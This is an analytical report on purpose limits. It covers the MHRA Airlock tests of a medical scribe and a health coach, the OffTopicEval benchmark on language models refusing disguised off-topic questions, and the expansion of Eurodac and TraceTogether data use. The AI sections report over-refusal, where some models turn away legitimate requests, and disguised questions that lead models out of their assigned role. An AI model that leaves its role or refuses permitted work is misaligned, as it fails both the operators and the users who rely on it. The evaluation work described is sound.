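The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test products against rules that don't quite fit them. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven products from 51 applications, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Two of the seven, TORTUS and Nu, concerned the scope of intended purpose. TORTUS is a scribe used across the NHS, and Nu is a health coach in the app of the online healthcare company Numan.

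TORTUS has two safeguards. An input filter checks any text the clinician types to supplement the recording, and blocks requests outside the scribe's purpose, such as one for a treatment plan. An output check compares each statement in the draft note with the recording and the typed text, then removes or rewrites unsupported statements.

TORTUS tested both safeguards on simulated consultations and on 580 real ones. It ran the real consultations through a parallel copy of the system, so the tests did not alter the notes that clinicians saw. TORTUS explains how it measured "drift" from the intended purpose in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). Software split each note into short pieces and picked out those that the consultation did not support. A language model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether each unsupported piece could change a diagnosis, change a prescription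 or otherwise affect clinical decisions. If any piece could, the whole note was marked as drifting.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Input filter only | 42% | 30% |
| Output check only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The output check worked in both settings. The input filter helped in the simulations but had no statistically significant effect in real use, so the small difference between 17 and 20 per cent does not show that it did harm. The filter's results probably differed between the two settings because the testers had added a prompt to every simulated consultation to divert the scribe from its task. Clinicians rarely try to do that, and they typed in extra text in only 15 per cent of the real consultations.

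The MHRA concludes that a maker who relies on artificial tests may prepare for conditions that seldom occur and miss the ones that do. That is fair, but an ordinary week of consultations is also a poor test of a filter meant for rare, deliberate misuse, because no such misuse may occur that week.

The MHRA's programme report describes the 39 per cent drift figure as out-of-scope performance, but much of what the company counted was plain error. In one flagged note, the scribe wrote that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which nobody had said. A false entry like that could badly mislead a doctor, but the scribe was still doing its job of writing notes. The measure can also miss real departures from purpose, because it examines only unsupported statements. It would not detect a scribe that picked out the most worrying symptoms a patient had mentioned and put them first.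 The MHRA says that deliberately designing a scribe to prioritise symptoms in this way may indicate a wider intended purpose.

TORTUS tested its own product and analysed the results itself. It had hoped to develop its scoring questions with experts at a workshop and have clinicians apply them, but the workshop did not produce the questions, and the company wrote them later. A separate Airlock project on hospital discharge summaries found that using a language model as a judge did not provide enough assurance by itself.

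The company argued that drift had moved its scribe, registered in Class I, into "Class IIa functional territory". Under the July guidance, unintended errors alone would not put it there. But the product's official purpose has since changed. During the Airlock, the company described TORTUS as "purely to support administrative purposes". On 1 July, TORTUS (2026) announced a Class IIa certificate under which the product is "a clinical decision support tool" that assists professionals "in the diagnostic pathway". Its listed outputs are still summaries, notes, letters and clinical codes. The wider purpose brought an independent review, which patients should welcome. It also means that when a product doesn't match its stated purpose, the maker can rewrite the purpose instead of changing the product.

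### A health coach in four versions

Numan's question was when a wellness product becomes a medical one. Nu gives advice on food, exercise and habits to people on a weight-loss programme, some of whom take obesity drugs. The company described four versions of it:

1. Nu gives general lifestyle support.
2. It also uses personal data such as sleep, diet and activity.
3. It also discusses blood test results that a clinician has reviewed.
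4. It also remembers past conversations and results, and tailors its advice over time.

Regulators, clinicians, companies and patient representatives discussed these versions at a workshop on 5 February 2026. Numan had built a prototype of the fourth version but could not demonstrate it because of technical problems. Participants therefore gave opinions about product descriptions, and the workshop did not measure how often a real coach leaves its scope.

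The participants readily accepted general lifestyle support as non-medical. They had doubts about blood tests, especially about explaining a result in light of one person's circumstances. They compared telling a user that her iron is low with telling her that she has an iron deficiency, and noted that even the milder statement becomes more medical if the coach adds that she should take supplements. They did not agree on an exact boundary.

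Participants' judgements also depended on how the organisers put the question. They treated particular words and disclaimers as important signals when discussing purpose statements in the abstract, but cared much more about what a product did when they considered a complete one. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* lists verbs that participants thought implied a medical purpose, including "diagnose", "screen" and "assess", but they agreed that single words were not enough. Some thought that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, which is ordinary lifestyle advice, could be medical advice for a patient on obesity medication.

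Under existing MHRA guidance, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson. It is therefore risky for makers to rely on the participants' view that "You may have this disease" is less likely than "You have this disease" to make a product a medical device.

### The evidence a maker should keep

The MHRA's programme report recommends that makers keep demonstrating a product's intended purpose for as long as the product is in use. The evidence should come from the product's design, the limits on its outputs, continuing measurements and the arrangements for human review. Makers should also show regulators example outputs and typical user journeys, because wording and disclaimers are not enough on their own. They should periodically review new features together. Memory, blood results and personal advice may each look harmless in a coaching product, but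 together they begin to resemble patient monitoring.

Human review also needs monitoring. With both safeguards on, the consultation supported 98.9 per cent of the pieces in TORTUS's real notes, leaving about one in ninety unsupported. A doctor who finds nothing wrong in a week of notes may start approving them without reading them. Workshop participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each note, and the MHRA's report also mentions how much they edit. Both measures are indirect, because a quick approval could also mean the note was short and correct.

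These are recommendations, and the Airlock set no drift rate above which a maker must act. No one checks a Class I device's purpose statement before the device goes on sale. The MHRA is to consider publishing these statements, which would at least let hospitals and competitors compare them with the products. For products outside the device rules, workshop participants proposed a voluntary "Disqualification Statement" in which the maker explains why its product is not a device and how it keeps the product's functions from expanding.

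The participants also warned that people may turn to a general chatbot without strict limits if a regulated health tool refuses too many of their questions. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would solve the problem in theory, but the MHRA could not enforce it because general chatbots mostly fall outside the device rules.

### Four ways to restrict a model

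Developers have several ways to narrow what a general model does, and many products combine them.

**System instructions** are text that the deploying company places before the user's messages, such as "You are a hospital appointments assistant; decline anything else." They cost almost nothing, and the company can change them in minutes. But the model processes the instructions and the user's words as one stretch of text. Training makes the model likely to follow the instructions, but nothing in the software forces it to.

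**Filters** are separate programs, often smaller models, that check requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. TORTUS uses one filter for requests and one for answers. A company can add a filter without changing the main model, and can set how strict it is. A stricter filter catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more legitimate ones.

Further training changes the model itself. The developer collects requests inside and outside the intended task, pairs each with the desired answer or refusal, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it tends to respond that way. The restriction then no longer depends on written instructions, but training costs more, and the developer must repeat it for each new task. The model may still respond badly to kinds of request missing from the examples, and it usually retains the knowledge needed to answer requests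 outside the task.

**Removing abilities** targets that knowledge. A developer can leave a subject out of the training data, or train the model further to disrupt the internal processing behind unwanted answers. When this succeeds, it is the firmest of the four, because users cannot draw out an ability that the model lacks. It works better for subjects far from the model's task than for those close to it. A scribe does not need to be able to help with chemistry homework, but it must recognise symptoms and drug names to write them down, and much of the same knowledge would let it suggest a diagnosis.

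*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), an early comparison, found that two models answered irrelevant questions despite their system instructions. Disrupting the models' internal processing worked better on unfamiliar requests than ordinary further training did, and combining the two often worked best.

### OffTopicEval

The largest of these experiments tests system instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave language models 21 different roles, among them a bank helper, a personnel assistant and a medical appointment scheduler. Each role came with detailed instructions on what to do, what to refuse and how to word a refusal. The researchers then asked three kinds of question:

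- Questions within the role, fifty for each role in each language. ChatGPT-5 wrote them, and three people checked them.
- Plainly unrelated questions, 3,351 in each language, from a well-known collection of multiple-choice exam questions.
- Disguised questions, which another language model had reworded to look as though they belonged to the role.

A good assistant answers the first kind and refuses the others. The researchers call this ability "operational safety". To score it, they average the two refusal rates and then take the harmonic mean of that average, R, and the share of legitimate questions answered, A:

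score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the percentage of legitimate questions a model answers, and R, the average of its refusal rates on unrelated and disguised questions. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. GPT-5 answered 99.05 per cent of legitimate questions, and refused 98.38 per cent of the unrelated ones and 63.35 per cent of the disguised ones. Its R is therefore 80.87 and its score 89.04.

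The table gives results in English for 11 of the 26 models, in rounded percentages.

| Model | Legitimate questions answered | Unrelated questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 63 | 89 |
| Qwen-3 30B, with reasoning | 82 | 100 | 93 | 89 |
| Mistral 24B | 73 | 100 | 76 | 80 |
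| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97 | 99 | 37 | 80 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99 | 99 | 29 | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 98 | 93 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 8 | 78 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100 | 70 | 4 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100 | 25 | 2 | 24 |

Most of the models Lei and colleagues evaluated kept to their role when a question was obviously foreign to it, but many failed to when the question merely looked relevant. They conclude that all the models remain highly unsafe in this sense. This fairly describes many of the models, but is too sweeping for the two that refused at least 95 per cent of both kinds of out-of-scope question.

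Neither size nor reasoning reliably kept models to their task. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, raised the score of Qwen-3 30B from 65 to 89 but cut that of the slightly larger Qwen-3 32B from 72 to 34. Refusal rates also varied by language, with Qwen-3 235B refusing 29 per cent of disguised questions in English and 62 per cent in Hindi. A company that tests its assistant in only one language therefore learns little about how it behaves in others.

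A model that had lapsed once was also more likely to lapse again. The researchers took conversations in which a personnel assistant had already answered a disguised question, and then asked it more questions. Llama-3.3 70B had refused almost all unrelated questions in that role, but after a lapse it refused only 53 per cent. Mistral 24B still refused nearly all unrelated questions, but its refusals of disguised ones fell from 93 to 29 per cent. Tests that ask single questions may therefore overstate how well a product stays on task in long conversations.

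Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this signals a risk of more serious failures. The link is plausible but unproven, since a model may be much more willing to answer an exam question than a request for a customer's bank details. They cite as a warning an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about fares, but this gives their argument little support because the chatbot was meant to answer questions about fares.

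The design also leaves out the hardest requests. The three checkers kept a legitimate question only if they all agreed that it belonged to the role, which removed borderline cases. The forbidden questions came from school and university subjects, whereas the maker of a medical scribe worries about requests closer to its task, such as a doctor asking what a patient's cough might mean. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for the models companies deploy now.

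### Reminding the model of its role

The researchers tried two simple fixes that add text after the user's question. One is a reminder to follow the model's system instructions. The other is an instruction to restate the question in its simplest form before responding, which tends to expose a disguised question.

The reminder raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 54 to 95, higher than GPT-5 scored with either fix, and Qwen-3 30B's (without reasoning) from 65 to 92. Both models evidently already had much of the ability to stay in role, but the original instructions had not brought it out.

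The reminder made other models refuse more questions of every kind, including legitimate ones. Gemma-3 27B answered 37 per cent of legitimate questions, down from 74 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 97 to 57 per cent. In Hindi, Mistral 24B answered 19 per cent with the reminder. Restating the question did less harm in several cases and raised GPT-5's score from 89 to 92, but it also lowered Gemma's. A company would need to test either fix on its own model, role and languages before relying on it.

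Lei and colleagues also tried activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state towards obedience to its role while it produces an answer. On three smaller models and two roles, scores rose by 3 to 17 points. The method requires access to the model's internals and a long search for the right settings, so a company that only rents a model from its developer usually can't use it.

### A day's errors at a hospital

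Suppose a hospital's appointments assistant receives 10,000 requests a day. Of these, 9,500 concern appointments, 450 are plainly about something else, and 50 are out-of-scope requests that look like appointment questions. This mix is invented, but the error rates in the next table are the ones Lei and colleagues measured across all 21 roles in English. Multiplying the size of each group by the model's error rate for that kind of request gives the expected number of mistakes. GPT-5, for example, would be expected to answer about 26 out-of-scope requests a day (450 × 1.62% + 50 × 36.65%).

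| Model | Legitimate requests refused per day | Out-of-scope requests answered per day |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 498 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 26 |
| GPT-5, restating the question | 152 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 36 | 184 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, with the reminder | 162 | 14 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same overall score, but they would make very different mistakes at the hospital. Gemini would answer about one out-of-scope request and turn away nearly 500 patients with proper questions, so about half of its refusals would be mistakes. Claude would turn away 18 patients with proper questions and answer 24 requests it should have refused. A hospital might prefer Claude if the out-of-scope answers are about geography, but Gemini if they are about drug doses.

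Restating the question raises GPT-5's score by three points, but in this hospital it would prevent eight out-of-scope answers a day and cause 62 more wrongful refusals. Legitimate requests are so much more common than out-of-scope ones that a small rise in their error rate adds more errors than a large fall in the out-of-scope error rate removes. The trade-off is better for Llama, where the reminder would prevent 170 out-of-scope answers a day and cause 126 more wrongful refusals.

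A product that works well with ordinary patients could do much worse once people set out to misuse it. If disguised requests rose from 50 to 500 a day, GPT-5 would answer about 190 out-of-scope requests and Claude Opus 4.1 about 46.

The hospital could add an output filter. If the filter caught nine in ten of GPT-5's stray answers and wrongly blocked one in a hundred good ones, about three stray answers would remain each day, and another 94 patients would get no help. Even these figures assume that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, but if one language model treats a request as harmless, another may well do the same.

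### A permitted task for a forbidden end

All these tests compare a request or an answer with a description of the task, but they do not check what the user wants the answer for. Suppose a personnel assistant's job is to explain company policy, and someone asks it how much notice an employee must give before parental leave. An expectant mother may ask this to plan her leave, while her manager may ask it to find a pretext for dismissing her before she gives notice. OffTopicEval would count an answer to either of them as a success, because the question falls within the assistant's role.

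The same gap affects recruitment. A chatbot that refuses to rank job applicants may still summarise CVs one at a time, and a recruiter can sort people by the summaries. Similarly, an insurer can later search a scribe's accurate note for reasons to reject a claim. Making the model refuse more reliably would not help in either case, because it did only what its maker had promised.

To detect such uses, someone would have to look beyond the text at who has access, what they do with the results and whether the pattern fits the stated purpose. That requires records, but TORTUS does not routinely store recordings, transcripts or notes, and it deletes those it holds for quality checks within 14 days. This protects patients' privacy but leaves an auditor little evidence of how a clinic used the scribe.

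## Eurodac: an asylum fingerprint database opened to the police

Eurodac is the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. For most of its history, it has only compared new prints with those it already holds and reported whether they match. EU legislators set its purpose in a regulation in 2000 and passed new laws widening that purpose in 2013 and 2024. Eurodac therefore shows how well a purpose limit holds when the legislators who set it can also change it.

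### One question about asylum claims

The Dublin Convention, which European governments signed in 1990, makes one member state responsible for examining each asylum claim. The choice of state can depend on where the person entered the EU or first applied. Many applicants have no papers, so officials needed some other way to find out whether another country had already registered them. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) set up Eurodac to help determine the responsible state and to help apply the Convention in other ways.

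Suppose a woman lands in Greece in January and the border police take her fingerprints. In March she applies for asylum in Austria, where officials take her prints again and send them to Eurodac's central unit. The unit finds a match and returns the Greek record, which shows her sex, a reference number, and where and when the police stopped her. Austria checks the match and can then ask Greece to take over her claim.

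Eurodac kept asylum applicants' fingerprints for ten years and those of people caught crossing a border irregularly for two years. If the police found someone living in a country without permission, they could check that person's prints against those of asylum applicants, but Eurodac did not store the person's prints. Nobody under 14 had to give fingerprints.

Some of these rules built the purpose into the database. Eurodac held no names, so a detective with only a suspect's name could not have looked him up. States could search one another's records only by comparing fingerprints. Once a country recognised someone as a refugee, the central unit blocked the record and stopped reporting matches to it. The regulation also required member states to penalise any use of the data contrary to Eurodac's purpose.

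### Police access in 2013

In November 2005, less than five years after the Council adopted the original Eurodac regulation, the European Commission suggested that security authorities could consult the database in well-defined cases. The European Parliament and Council took up this idea in *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013), adopted on 26 June 2013. It applied from 20 July 2015, according to EMN Belgium (2013), part of the European Migration Network.

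The article on Eurodac's purpose still named only the asylum rules, and a separate paragraph covered police access. But the preamble described police access as "a change of the original purpose of Eurodac" and acknowledged that the change interfered with the right to private life.

Police could search Eurodac only under strict conditions. A detective with an unidentified fingerprint from a murder scene first had to search her own country's fingerprint databases, those of other member states where possible, and the EU's database of visa applicants. She could request a Eurodac search only if none of these identified the person. Her request went to a verifying authority, which could belong to the same organisation but had to act independently. It checked that the request related to a specific case of terrorism or other serious crime, and that there were reasonable grounds to expect the search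 to help substantially. In an emergency, the authority could make these checks after the search. Europol, the EU's police agency, faced similar conditions.

Because the 2013 regulation still kept names out of Eurodac, a detective who found a match learned which country had taken the prints and had to ask that country who the person was. Units that dealt exclusively with national security intelligence could not request Eurodac searches.

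The reform cut the time that border-crossers' fingerprints were stored from two years to 18 months. But it also ended the blocking of refugees' records and let the police search them for three years after a country had granted protection.

### Ten purposes in 2024

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1358*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted on 14 May 2024, lists ten purposes for Eurodac in its first article. They now cover support for the asylum system in general, resettlement, the control of irregular immigration, child protection, police work, visa and travel checks, and the production of statistics. The law professor Steve Peers (2024), who compares the old and new rules in detail, sums up the earlier purpose as support for the Dublin system with some police access.

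Visa authorities deciding on applications and the national offices that will vet visa-free travellers can read Eurodac records but not alter them. Immigration authorities can use the data to identify people for deportation. They can also pass data to a person's country of origin for that purpose if the state that supplied the record agrees, but they must not reveal that the person applied for asylum. The earlier regulations contained no such exception for deportations.

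The police also gained the ability to search by name or other personal details, and a match now returns a name, a photograph and, where available, a scan of an identity document. They must still search other databases first, unless the EU's shared store of identity data shows that Eurodac has a record. If those searches produce a match, they may still go on to search Eurodac. The rules no longer include the sentence that excluded intelligence units.

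| | 2000 | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Identifying data | Fingerprints, sex | Fingerprints, sex | Also face, names, nationality, birth details, documents |
| Storage: asylum applicants | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Storage: irregular border-crossers | 2 years | 18 months | 5 years |
| Storage: people found staying illegally | None | None | 5 years |
| Police searches | None | By fingerprint | By fingerprint or personal details; by face later |
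| Police access to refugees' records | None | For 3 years after protection | Until erasure |

Legislators added a few protections for children. To use the data of a child under 14 against that child, police need further grounds to consider it necessary for investigating a serious crime the child is suspected of committing.

The new rules took effect on 12 June 2026, together with the wider asylum reforms that Euronews' *EU Migration Pact* (2026) describes. At launch, a fault during a scheduled update disrupted service in several member states, and countries were still connecting gradually, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*. An EU spokesman called such glitches normal on the first day of a new system.

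For now, Eurodac only stores facial images and sends them out after a fingerprint match. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the database, has until 12 June 2027 to study whether facial recognition would be reliable enough, including for children. Officials already photograph six-year-olds, although no one has established that the software works on them. The European Parliament and Council require facial recognition software within a year of the study's conclusion, but do not specify what happens if the results are poor.

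### Reasons and objections

In 2013, legislators defended police access by saying that investigators need "the fullest and most up-to-date information". That reason would justify opening almost any public database to the police. Their better, more specific argument was that a fingerprint may be the only evidence at a crime scene, and if the person who left it has no criminal record, an asylum database may be the only place to find a match. They also accepted that the threshold for police access must be much higher than for criminal databases, because Eurodac registers people whom nobody suspects of a crime.

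In 2024 the EU's legislators added that police must deal with suspects who use several identities, and that authorities struggle to identify people they want to deport. They justified taking younger children's data as a way to trace missing children and reunite families. Facial images were meant to help identify people with damaged fingertips.

The European Data Protection Supervisor opposed police access in September 2012. The Supervisor argued that the existence of the data did not justify a new use that could seriously harm people, and that the Commission had not shown why asylum seekers should be singled out. In a September 2016 opinion on the proposal that led to the 2024 regulation, the Supervisor warned that Eurodac's wider scope raised problems of purpose limitation, and asked for a full assessment of its effects on privacy and of the need for facial images.

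The worry is that police access to Eurodac can single out asylum seekers. Suppose two men with clean records, one a citizen and the other an asylum seeker, leave fingerprints at an armed robbery. Police can identify the asylum seeker through Eurodac, but there may be no comparable database of innocent citizens. Legislators took this concern seriously enough to order evaluations of whether police access leads to indirect discrimination, but they did not remove the cause of that disparity.

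Neither regulation's preamble estimates how many crimes police could solve with Eurodac, and recorded police use is modest. At the end of 2025 the database held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints, 6.8 million of them from asylum applications, according to eu-LISA's *Eurodac 2025 annual statistics factsheet* (2026). One person can account for several sets by applying more than once. Authorities submitted 1.1 million sets during the year, 18 per cent fewer than in 2024. National police forces and Europol together made 1,103 searches, or about one for every thousand sets submitted.

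Supporters of the 2013 conditions can argue that the low number of searches shows the conditions worked, because police did not search Eurodac routinely. The Supervisor's side can argue that a database police used so rarely was hardly essential to fighting crime. The number of searches can't settle this, because a single search might solve a murder or find nothing. Police access also affects more people than the number of searches suggests, since each crime-scene print is compared with the records of millions. All the 2025 searches took place under the older, stricter rules, so they are a poor guide to what will happen now that police can search by name.

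### What the purpose limit achieved

One view is that the limit worked because it meant every extension had to be made publicly. Without it, a police force might have gained access through a quiet agreement with the immigration office. Instead, almost ten years passed between the Commission's suggestion in 2005 and the first lawful police searches in 2015. The European Parliament, which had only given an opinion in 2000, had to approve both later regulations. Police access came with an independent check and a log of each search, recording its exact purpose and the official who made it. Supervisory authorities can inspect those logs, so an officer who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity runs a real risk of being caught.

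The other view is that once the data existed, no limit on them lasted. Much in the table supports this view. Eurodac now holds names, the minimum age has fallen from 14 to six, and legislators have dropped both the blocking of refugees' records and the rule against storing the prints of people found staying illegally. The penalties are as severe as before but cover much less. The 2024 regulation still requires states to punish processing contrary to the purposes in Article 1, but that article now lists ten purposes, which include uses that would once have been offences.

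Some of Eurodac's limits have nevertheless lasted. Police may still search it only in a specific case involving a serious crime, an independent authority still checks their requests, and Eurodac still erases asylum applicants' records after ten years, or earlier if they become EU citizens. These limits mostly concern how officials may use the database. Limits on whose data it contains, what it records about them and which purposes it serves proved much weaker.

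The public votes also protected asylum seekers less than the first view suggests. Asylum seekers cannot vote in European elections, so legislators faced few electoral consequences for extending the use of their data. Future applicants can learn of a new use before they give their fingerprints, but the change comes too late for people already registered to respond. Someone who gave fingerprints in 2010, when the only stated purpose was to allocate asylum claims, could still have a record in Eurodac when police access began in 2015.

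Whether this is function creep depends on the reform. Koops's definition requires a change that people fail to recognize as a change, but in 2013 legislators openly called police access a change of purpose. In 2024 they described the same access as "a further development to the original purpose", which presents a new use as an extension of the old one and so comes closer to Koops's definition. The looser conditions for police searches fit Naarttijärvi's idea of a safeguard rollback better, because the aim of fighting serious crime stayed the same while the limits on pursuing it weakened.

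### What carries over to AI models

Developers who want to hold a general AI model to one purpose often try to narrow what it can do. Eurodac shows the risk of relying on that alone. Its function, matching fingerprints, was very narrow, but asylum officials, detectives and deportation officers all have reasons to identify people. Eurodac needed no new ability to serve most of them, just as the medical scribe needed none for an insurer to search its notes later.

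New uses of Eurodac are easier to notice than new uses of a general-purpose model. Eurodac has one operator and a limited number of official access points, and connecting another authority requires a legal basis and usually some engineering. Much of its growth also required officials to collect more data, such as photographs and names, which is hard to do unnoticed. A company that already has access to a general-purpose model can switch from drafting letters to ranking job applicants by typing a different request. No parliament votes on that change, and it may go unnoticed unless the company or the provider keeps records of such requests and someone examines them.

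## TraceTogether: contact-tracing data in criminal investigations

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Singapore used an app called TraceTogether to find people who had been near someone infected. A minister promised that its data would serve only that purpose, but the police could obtain the data under an existing general power. Singapore therefore didn't need a new law to give the police access, whereas EU legislators had to pass one before detectives could search Eurodac.

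### How the app recorded contacts

GovTech, the government's technology agency, released TraceTogether on 20 March 2020 to help contact tracers, who normally rely on interviews and so miss the strangers a patient cannot name.

Suppose two strangers, Mei and Ravi, sit side by side on a bus for half an hour. A government server has given each of their phones a series of short-lived identifiers derived from a permanent one. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) explains this method when comparing such systems with the one it proposes. The phones broadcast these identifiers over Bluetooth, and each stores the ones it receives. The encrypted log stays on the phone, contains no GPS location, and is deleted after 25 days.

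If Mei tests positive, the government sends her a PIN, which she must enter to upload her log. Contact tracers at the health ministry decrypt the log, find Ravi and can order him into quarantine. Only the ministry holds the key, according to GovTech's *Two reasons why Singapore is sticking with TraceTogether’s protocol*.

### The promise and the police power

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's digital programme, said that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. The government needed far more people to join, so it began handing out small Bluetooth tokens to people without suitable phones. By November it had also tied the next stage of reopening to a 70 per cent sign-up rate. Opposition leader Pritam Singh told Parliament that the country had reportedly reached that rate on 21 December, up from about 50 per cent two weeks earlier (Singh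 (2021), in *COVID-19 Temporary Measures Amendment Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*).

Two weeks later, on 4 January 2021, a member of Parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, answered that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let them obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether's (Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day Balakrishnan explained that section 20 of the code allows the police to order anyone to produce data. He said, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*).

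He had known of the mistake for about two months. In late October a member of the public asked him whether he was sure the data would not be used in murder cases, according to the news site Mothership (2021). His staff checked and told him that the code applied and that the police had already made one request. He then discussed with cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data. During this time the sign-up campaign continued and the June assurance remained uncorrected.

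In May 2020, before the minister's assurance, Troncoso and colleagues publicly warned that in centralised systems such as TraceTogether, law enforcement with access to the server's keys could identify people from their Bluetooth identifiers. Their warning was technical, so someone in government still had to ask whether the police had a legal right to that access.

The police had requested the data once, while investigating a murder committed in May 2020. They obtained nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app (Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). The detectives had made routine use of an ordinary power, and Balakrishnan pointed out that the same power covers phone and bank records. The comparison leaves out that TraceTogether's users were recruited with a promise that their data would serve a single purpose, whereas banks do not recruit customers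 with such a promise.

### The law of February 2021

On 8 January the government acknowledged "our error" and announced legislation, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) (MDDI is Singapore's digital ministry). It introduced an urgent bill on 1 February, and Parliament passed it that month. Under section 82 in Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), public agencies may use identifiable contact-tracing data only for contact tracing, and the police may obtain it only to investigate or prosecute a serious offence. The bill lists seven categories:

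- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately inflicting life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, where the fugitive is likely to cause imminent harm
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault

Section 82 overrides every other written law, which closes the gap that the Criminal Procedure Code had left. Anyone who receives an unlawful order for the data may refuse it. An official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. Ministers cannot add offences to the list by decree. Tan said that only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, with approval from the Criminal Investigation Department. He rejected members' requests to include lesser offences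 such as molestation.

The law gave the police less access than they had under the Criminal Procedure Code, but more than the minister had promised. The promise is the fairer standard for judging the law from the position of someone who signed up in November 2020, because the government had given her no other account of the rules.

Balakrishnan defended the exception by asking members to imagine parents who find their kidnapped child's token and beg the police to unlock it. Probably nobody would refuse in that one case. But the benefit of police access goes to a victim everyone can picture, whereas the harm, if people stop carrying their tokens, is extra infections that nobody can trace back to the policy. One fruitless request is too little evidence to judge how large the benefit was.

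The law also required officials to delete the data once the minister decided that the pandemic no longer called for it. They had deleted all of it by 1 February 2024 except the data from the murder case, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The police are keeping that data indefinitely because a court challenge to the conviction or sentence could come many years later and oblige them to disclose it. Keeping it protects the defendant, but Balakrishnan had told Parliament in February 2021 that data used in investigations would be deleted when court proceedings ended. The deletion duty in section 82 does not apply to the police file because it covers only the contact-tracing systems and the copies that agencies used for tracing.

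### Trust and use

The disclosure did almost no visible damage to TraceTogether's uptake. Participation was 78 per cent on 5 January 2021. Over the next month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 joined. By 30 April the programme had 4,923,054 users, about 92 per cent of everyone over six, and only 1,155 people had asked to leave (Balakrishnan (2021), *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*). Departures later rose but remained rare, with about 5,900 between January 2021 and April 2022 (Teo (2022), *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme*).

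These numbers measure trust poorly, because people increasingly needed TraceTogether to enter public places, and the same people could evidently use it more while disliking it more. In the survey behind *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools After the COVID-19 Lockdown*, uptake climbed quickly after the government announced compulsory check-ins in October 2020. The researchers also scored the tone of people's stated concerns about contact-tracing technology, which was most negative in January 2021, when the police story broke.

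RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt’s Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021) summarises a news report in which some users said they would use the app or token less. A user who switched off Bluetooth after checking in at a restaurant would still have counted as a participant. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore to mitigate COVID-19 spread* found that registration was close to 100 per cent, but that patients who were supposed to upload their logs showed only moderate compliance. Distrust may explain part of that gap, but so may illness, confusion or a flat battery.

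### Matching on the phone

Apple and Google released a different system in May 2020. GAO's *Exposure Notification* (2021), a study by the US Congress's audit office, describes how it works. On the same bus ride, it would differ from TraceTogether at nearly every step:

1. Mei's phone creates its own random key each day and derives its changing identifiers from that key. In TraceTogether, a government server issued them and knew whose they were.
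2. The two phones exchange identifiers and each keeps a list, much as in TraceTogether.
3. Mei tests positive, and the health authority gives her a code. If she chooses to enter it, her phone uploads its own recent keys. A TraceTogether user uploaded the list of devices she had been near.
4. Every other phone regularly downloads the keys of people who have tested positive, works out which identifiers those keys produced, and looks for them in its own list. In TraceTogether, the health ministry did the matching.
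5. Ravi's phone finds a match, estimates his risk from the signal strength and the length of the contact, and shows him a warning. No official learns that he received it.

If detectives had a murder victim's phone but no suspect, they could use the phone's TraceTogether log and the ministry's key to identify every user who had recently spent time near the victim. With the Apple and Google system, the log is a list of random numbers that no authority can turn into names. The central server would not help either, because it holds only the keys of people who reported an infection and has no record of whom they met. This design prevents police from searching for unknown contacts, but if they already had a suspect's phone, they could in principle compare it with the victim's and show that the two phones had been close together.

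Balakrishnan stressed that TraceTogether also kept its logs on people's own devices. The logs did stay there until a patient uploaded them, but this matters less than it seems, because the ministry held the key and the register of users. Decryption depended on that register because, by his own account, once officials deleted the registration details of a user who left the programme, nobody could decrypt the data her device had exchanged with others.

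### Limits by promise and limits by design

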